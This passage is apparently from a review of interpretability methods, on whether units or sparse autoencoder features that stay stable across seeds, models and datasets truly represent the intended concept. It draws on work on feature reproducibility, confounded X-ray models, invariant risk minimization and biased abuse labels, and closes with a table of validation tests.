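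The result is less clear-cut for a task with more steps. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word was sufficient, and flipping it reversed the answer, but the model still scored 0.80 or higher without it. Schiffman also had to remove a second core at the repeated name. The smallest pairs of cores that passed every test had 16 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and 143 in Gemma 2, so the size of the core differs between models.

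The connection between the two sites carried over better between models. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the last word from the core at the name. After a swap at the name, a model's own matrix explained 77% of the change at the last word on average, and one transferred from another model explained 60%. Shuffling the alignment between the models reduced the transferred matrix's figure to about 0%. The task does not determine this matrix in any obvious way, so the 60% is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the single axis for agreement.

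### Retraining the sparse autoencoder

Researchers who look for a core among learned features face another source of random variation, because the autoencoder that defines the features also starts from random weights. They can retrain the autoencoder while keeping the language model fixed, then compare the feature directions easily because they all lie in the same activation space. This comparison shows how much the features depend on the autoencoder, but not whether a new language model would have the same features.

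In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. Each had 16,384 features and allowed 64 to be active at once. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

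The unstable features mostly respond to the spelling of words. Automatic descriptions of them include words containing "cran" and words starting with "Tro", while those of stable features include reflexive pronouns and the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

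Unstable features still share some structure across runs. Their directions are concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, and the main directions of that part in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues think that each run learns different directions within roughly the same subspace. In an artificial example, they placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane and 80 others throughout a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the shared subspace is not very specific, since its effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space and a random subspace of that size would capture 60% of any direction on average.

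With more training, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%. The researchers built a more stable autoencoder by pooling the features of several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. The features they kept are close to an invariant core across seeds, although the further training made some of them less reproducible.

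When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of their features recurred across training runs, yet many features still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal features that don't reflect anything the model learned, even when their descriptions seem plausible.

How many features recur depends on how many the autoencoder may use at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of three limits on Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs:

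| Features active at once | Stable features | Features active often enough to study |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

Most features were never active at the highest limit, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable. This is probably because the limit hardly restricts the solution. The activations have 512 dimensions, and any 512 independent directions can reproduce them exactly. When an autoencoder can use 256 features at once, many solutions are good, and the initial weights can determine which one training reaches.

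Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because a direction with no close alternatives should be easy to find again. How close a feature was to its ten nearest neighbours predicted its stability with an AUROC of 0.816. Matched features were active on the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90), while the next-best matches were not (0.03 at most), which suggests that features in crowded regions were not simply being matched to the wrong neighbour. All the runs read the data in the same order, which probably makes features recur more often than they otherwise would. The researchers did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the model.

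### Stable as in distinguishable

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, report that more stable features have clearer meanings. They measure stability by whether the features in a single dictionary can be told apart when several are active together, not by whether features return after retraining.

Let K be the largest number of features active at once and μ the greatest similarity between any two, under an inner product adapted to the dictionary. If

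μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then no two different combinations of up to K features can produce the same activations. To see why, suppose that two combinations did. Their difference would be a combination of at most 2K features that adds up to zero. Take the feature with the largest coefficient, c. The other features, at most 2K − 1 of them, would have to cancel it, but each can contribute at most μ|c| along its direction. Their total is less than |c|, so they can't.

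Real dictionaries rarely satisfy this condition for every pair of features and every input. The stability score is the largest share q for which the condition holds when μ is replaced by the similarity that a share q of feature pairs do not exceed, and K by the number of active features that a share q of inputs do not exceed. For an autoencoder that always uses 50 features, the condition requires similarities below 1/99, or about 0.01. Such autoencoders scored only 39% to 54% in two Gemma models. Hu and colleagues' design, which lets a feature be active only when its value is far enough above or below zero, scored over 98% in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

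To measure how clear the features' meanings were, they sampled ten features at each place in the model and up to ten inputs that activate each one. They scored each feature by the largest share of its inputs that fit a single pattern. They used a language model with manual checks to judge this, except for images, which people judged. The rank correlation between stability and clarity was 0.71 across 40 averages, each for one autoencoder design on one model and dataset.

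This suggests that dictionaries with more distinguishable features also tend to have features with clearer meanings. It doesn't show that the clearer features within a dictionary are the more distinguishable ones, because each dictionary has only one stability score. The 40 averages also come from only five designs, which differ in other ways besides stability. Hu and colleagues consider distinguishability necessary but not sufficient for a feature to have a single meaning, since a well-separated feature might not correspond to any human category. When they matched features to the categories of HowNet, a hand-annotated dictionary of concepts, only about 1% of the categories needed a single feature, and most needed more than six.

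The correlation also doesn't show that clear features would come back with a new seed. The two kinds of stability can rank the same designs differently. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the classic design, which penalises activity without a threshold, was the most reproducible, with 76% to 81% of features stable, against 60% to 62% for a design with a one-sided threshold. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, the threshold design was more distinguishable than the classic one in six of eight cases. Lim and colleagues' result suggests the same tension within a dictionary, because the features that recur most often have the closest neighbours, which makes them harder to tell apart.

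## When does a stable set of units stand for the wrong concept?

Yan and colleagues illustrate the danger of a wrong explanation with a hypothetical chest X-ray model. The model seems to base a diagnosis of pneumonia on a neuron for lung opacity, the white haze that pneumonia causes on an X-ray, but the neuron responds to one hospital's markings. Comparing datasets would expose such a neuron if the markings were unrelated to opacity in at least one of them. If the markings accompanied opacity in every dataset, the neuron would still look stable, because the comparison can only rule out confounds that vary between datasets.

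Real networks pick up this kind of information. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. A network could identify where an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases. Knowing the source helps to predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

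A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same mixture. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it was 0.815. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals than when the rates were equal, but it did not improve on images from Indiana. They didn't look for individual neurons, so we don't know whether any single neuron tracked the hospital.

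### A marker that works in three datasets

Suppose a researcher has three X-ray datasets, and half of the images in each show lung opacity. One unit detects opacity and is right 85% of the time. Another detects only a hospital marking, which usually appears on images with opacity and is usually absent from the rest. In a fourth dataset, the marking appears at random.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the marker unit | Accuracy of the opacity unit |
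|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 85% |
| Second | 90% | 85% |
| Third | 95% | 85% |
| Fourth | 50% | 85% |

A rule that keeps the most accurate unit selects the marker unit in all three original datasets, so the core is perfectly stable but represents the wrong concept. A rule that keeps every unit above 80% selects both units, and the overlap doesn't show which one detects opacity. More images from the same three sources would only make the researcher more certain of the first three rows, as with the sampling bounds for neuron labels.

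A probe may not rely on the right unit even if that unit is in the core. If the opacity and marker units make their errors independently, the best weight for a unit with accuracy a is proportional to ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 1.73 for the opacity unit and 2.20 or 2.94 for the marker unit. The probe's output therefore matches the marker unit's whenever the two units disagree, so the probe's accuracy in the fourth dataset is also 50%.

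The original datasets contain some evidence against the marker unit. Among 1,000 images in the first dataset, the marking and the opacity disagree in about 50. The marker unit is wrong on all of them, while the opacity unit should be right on about 42. But a researcher can pick out those 50 images only if they already suspect the marking. If the marking always agreed with the opacity, the dataset would have no such images.

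### Looking for a relation that stays the same

The marker's accuracy is high in all three datasets, but it isn't constant. Statisticians have developed methods that use such variation to separate causes from other predictors. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target, such as the activity of one gene, and a list of variables that might cause it. They also need data from several environments, meaning conditions that change some of the variables. Their method works like this:

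1. Take every possible subset of the variables, including the empty one.
2. Test whether the subset predicts the target in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
3. Keep only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

If S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ is the result, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the significance level of the tests. At α = 0.05, the method includes a variable that is not a direct cause at most 5% of the time.

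The guarantee assumes that the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment. The environments may change any variable except the target itself, and the main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its predictors.

Peters and colleagues' method intersects all the subsets of variables that look stable across environments. With only one environment, every subset can look stable, including the empty one, so the method returns nothing. This empty result means that the data are not sufficient to identify any causes. New environments rule out more subsets, so the set of identified causes can only grow. An invariant core changes in the opposite direction because it is an intersection of the selected units themselves. It starts with everything the rule selected in a single dataset and can only shrink as datasets are added.

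The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to units. In the X-ray example, the marker unit fails the test because, when it is on, the chance of opacity is 95% in the first dataset and 90% in the second. The two units together fail for the same reason. The opacity unit passes because, when it is on, the chance is 85% in each dataset. But the empty subset passes too, because half of the images in every dataset show opacity, so the method returns nothing.

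Changing the share of images that show opacity would not help. If only 10% did, an image where the opacity unit is on would have a 39% chance of opacity instead of 85%, and the opacity unit would fail as well. The method is designed to find causes of the target, but a unit's activation is an effect of what is in the image, not a cause of opacity in the patient's lungs.

For units, it makes more sense to test the relation in the other direction, from concept to unit. The opacity unit is on for 85% of images with opacity and 15% of those without, however common opacity is. The marker unit's rates are 95% and 5% in the first dataset but 90% and 10% in the second. With 100 images per dataset, a five-point difference in accuracy could easily be noise (the standard error is 3.7 points), but with 1,000 it would be fairly clear (the standard error is 1.2 points). This test can still reject the right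 unit, because opacity may be harder to see in one hospital's images than in another's.

### Training for invariance

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar idea to training. In its example, a network learns to recognise cows from photographs taken mostly in green pastures, then fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country are in pastures and 90% in another, the difference shows that the pasture is not part of what makes something a cow.

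Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same classifier w is the best possible one in every environment. Among these, it chooses the one with the smallest total error. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], evaluated at w = 1,

where R_e is the error in environment e and Φ now gives the prediction itself. The second term is zero if making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the error in that environment. A network that relies on the pasture should be more confident in the second country than in the first, so it can't satisfy both.

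Their main test closely resembles the marker example. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to classify whether each digit was below 5. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the shape of the digit matched the label only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set.

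| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM did worse in training because it gave up most of the information in the colour. It could do so only because colour was more reliable in one training set than in the other. If colour had been 90% reliable in both, the same classifier would have been best for both, and the penalty would not have pushed the network to ignore colour.

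### How many datasets would it take?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM succeeds. In its model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, but the relation changes for d_e "environmental" features. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor only when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, the solution with the lowest error uses environmental features.

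A stable set of units can stand for the wrong concept because unstable features can add up to something stable. Suppose opacity raises marker A by 3 standard deviations in the first dataset and 1 in the second, while it raises marker B by 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The sum A + B rises by 4 in both. If the two markers' noise is independent, the sum separates the groups by 4/√2, or about 2.8 standard deviations, in each dataset. It would look as stable as a real opacity detector that separates them by 2, and would be more accurate. In a third dataset where opacity raises each marker by 1, the sum rises by only 2, so it is no longer stable.

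A linear probe is a weighted sum of this kind, so a direction that performs equally well on two datasets could still combine two confounds. Text can vary in topic, length, tone, dialect and layout, so a researcher might need many datasets. Researchers also seldom know how many environmental features there are. Similar datasets provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. In the X-ray example, the first and third datasets have the same marker accuracy, so the third adds no evidence against the marker.

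The results are worse when the features combine nonlinearly. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data, but adds environmental features on all others. It is almost indistinguishable from the right predictor during training. If the environmental features' relation to the label reverses in a sufficiently different dataset, the predictor gets nearly every label wrong. A unit deep inside a neural network is also a nonlinear function of the input, so we can't rule out that it behaves similarly.

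These results show that bad solutions with low error exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Arjovsky and colleagues needed only two training sets for the coloured digits, and they suggest that two are often enough. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and found cases where the practical version of IRM still misses the invariant predictor.

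### Features that recur across prompts

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give an example of a core whose contents we can inspect. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness on the language model Gemma-2-2B. To find out what produced each probe's score, they used a transcoder, a second network that imitates part of each layer with a small number of learned features. They then traced which features contributed to the score on each of 100 prompts per concept.

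The contributing features varied from prompt to prompt, but those that best predicted a probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues call them a "stable mechanistic core". But all the prompts for a concept came from the same source or pool of sources, so the features were shown to be stable only across prompts, not across independent datasets. A random feature is also a weak comparison, as random neurons were for the Python constructs.

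The features themselves are much narrower than the concepts:

- For toxicity, two features in the first layer carry most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to expletives and slurs.
- For sentiment, the most informative feature is present in 87 of 100 prompts and is about equally active on positive and negative film reviews. Another responds to superlatives, including those in names that express no opinion.
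- For reasoning, one feature contributes on 71 prompts that require several steps and on none that require only recall. It responds to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual".
- For truthfulness, one of the main features responds to place names, and another to the style of news reports.

The reasoning feature would pass almost any test of stability on these prompts. But a question can offer two options and require only recall, or require several steps without offering any options. The result probably reflects where the questions came from, since the multi-step questions were from HotpotQA and the recall questions were from TriviaQA.

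The toxicity data had a stronger control. Each toxic sentence came with a harmless rewrite on the same topic, which Palit and colleagues say prevents the probe from relying on topical keywords. But the probe could still rely on slurs, because a harmless rewrite usually has to remove them. To separate slurs from toxicity, a researcher would need polite threats, and slurs in harmless contexts such as a dictionary entry.

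Palit and colleagues also ablated the features that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the model's next word. The probe's score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. This shows that the features drive the probe, but a probe that detected slurs rather than toxicity would give the same result. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may capture style instead of the concept.

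### Reasoning features and stock phrases

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested directly whether features respond to a concept or to its usual wording. They compared written-out reasoning with ordinary web text, using two collections of reasoning and several models. In each of 22 configurations, they took the 100 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into the web text, which contained no reasoning.

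Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, including those with small effects and those that responded to only one of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main configurations, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of the features.

For 248 of the remaining features, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to and wrote counterexamples, which were texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. Every feature failed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or academic phrases such as "We are given", which can appear in any collection of written reasoning.

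The failure of all 248 features is less decisive because the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a search that long might find counterexamples to a feature for almost any concept. Running the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning would show how hard the test is to pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which they did not test.

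They offer a theoretical reason to expect sparse features to favour stable cues. Suppose an activation vector contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with length 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a typical length of 1, but it varies and spreads evenly over 100 other directions, so it typically measures 0.1 along each. A sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7, while nearly all the others disappear. By their bound, at most 0.3% of the varying part's squared length survives on average.

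The model is a simplification because it fixes the directions in advance instead of learning them. If real autoencoders behave similarly, though, a search for their most stable features will tend to find features for stock phrases.

### Other sources of a false core

Generic units, like the neurons that are active on almost any Python code, can also end up in a core. The sentiment feature found in 87 of 100 prompts may be one of them, since it also responds to slurs in the toxicity data. Palit and colleagues suggest that it represents the style of film reviews in the sentiment prompts and abusive language in the toxicity data. This resembles the case of BERT's neuron 221.

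Units for narrower or broader concepts are harder to recognise as wrong, because they respond to at least some of the right examples. Suppose half the messages in each dataset are toxic, 60% of the toxic ones contain a slur, and none of the harmless ones do. A unit for slurs then classifies 80% of the messages correctly in every dataset, although it misses every polite threat. A unit for mammals can also be mistaken for a unit for dogs. If half the images show dogs and only a tenth of the others show another mammal, it classifies 95% of them correctly. If all the other images showed cats, it would classify only 50% correctly. Both units are stable as long as the mixture of examples stays roughly the same across datasets.

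The labels themselves can contain the confound. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language resembled either African-American or white American English. Every classifier assigned tweets from the African-American English group to at least one abusive category more often. One classified 17.3% of them as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets from the other group, and another classified 17.8% as abusive, compared with 8.0%. The main exception was a category for racism, which one classifier assigned slightly more often to tweets from the white American English group.

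Nobody had labelled these test tweets for abuse, so part of the difference could be real. Davidson and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, and most of the differences persisted when they compared only tweets containing the same offensive word. The classifiers counted words and phrases and had no neurons to select from. But if a researcher used the five collections to look for abuse units in a language model, a unit for dialect could well appear in the core. The collections are also not fully independent. All five come from Twitter, two used the same list of hateful terms, and another partly relabelled tweets from an earlier one.

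In the X-ray example, a fourth dataset with a random marking exposed the wrong unit because the dataset's labels were correct. If annotators everywhere tend to mistake a dialect for abuse, a unit that also treats the dialect as abuse will score better than one that detects only abuse, even on new tweets. To expose that unit, the researcher needs labels that don't repeat the annotators' mistake.

### How much is stability worth?

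Selecting for stability is still useful because it removes units that work on only one dataset, and it can remove confounds that nobody has thought of. A targeted test can't do the latter, because someone has to suspect the marking before they can randomise it.

How much a researcher learns from a unit's stability depends on how likely the unit would have been to fail selection if it followed a confound. Let p be the chance that the rule selects a unit on a new dataset if the unit follows the concept, and q the chance if it follows a confound. If the datasets are independent, each new dataset on which the rule selects the unit multiplies the odds in favour of the concept by p/q.

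Suppose the odds start at 1 to 20, and p is 0.9. If a typical confound has an even chance of holding in a new dataset (q = 0.5), each success multiplies the odds by 1.8, and five successes bring them to nearly even. If the new datasets come from the same website and the confound almost always holds (q = 0.95), a success barely changes the odds. If the researcher randomises the suspected confound, so that a unit following it would pass only 5% of the time, one success multiplies the odds by 18. That is about as much as five successes on ordinary datasets, but it only helps rule out that confound.

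A stable but wrong unit may also be good enough for some purposes. If the marking accompanied lung opacity in every hospital, the marker unit would predict opacity well. But it would still give doctors a false explanation of the diagnosis, and it would fail as soon as a hospital changed its markings. Probes for truth have a similar weakness, since the one trained on expectation-inverted lying ranked ordinary statements backwards.

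The table lists tests that a researcher can combine, including the keyword controls used for programming constructs.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new examples from the same source | A selection that depends on a few chance examples | Every confound in that source |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets | Confounds that are absent or weak in at least one of them | Confounds and labelling errors they all share |
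| Compare how often the unit is on, with and without the concept, across datasets | Markers whose reliability changes | Markers that are equally reliable everywhere, and sums of markers that cancel out |
| Randomise or reverse a suspected marker | Dependence on that marker | Markers nobody suspects |
| Put the concept's usual words into text without the concept | Units that respond to those words alone | Units that respond to tone, layout or longer phrases |
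| Paraphrase examples of the concept | Units that need particular wording | Units that are active on everything |
| Select units for an unrelated concept | Generic units that recur for any concept | Units for a broader, related concept |
| Test every subtype of the concept and its closest neighbours | Units for a narrower or broader concept | Subtypes and neighbours missing from the test |
| Have people with a different background relabel the data | Errors specific to the first annotators | Errors that both groups make |
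| Train the model again | Accidents of one training run | Confounds in the training data |
| Ablate the units, with random and unrelated sets as controls | Units that merely accompany the model's answer | A model that itself relies on the confound |
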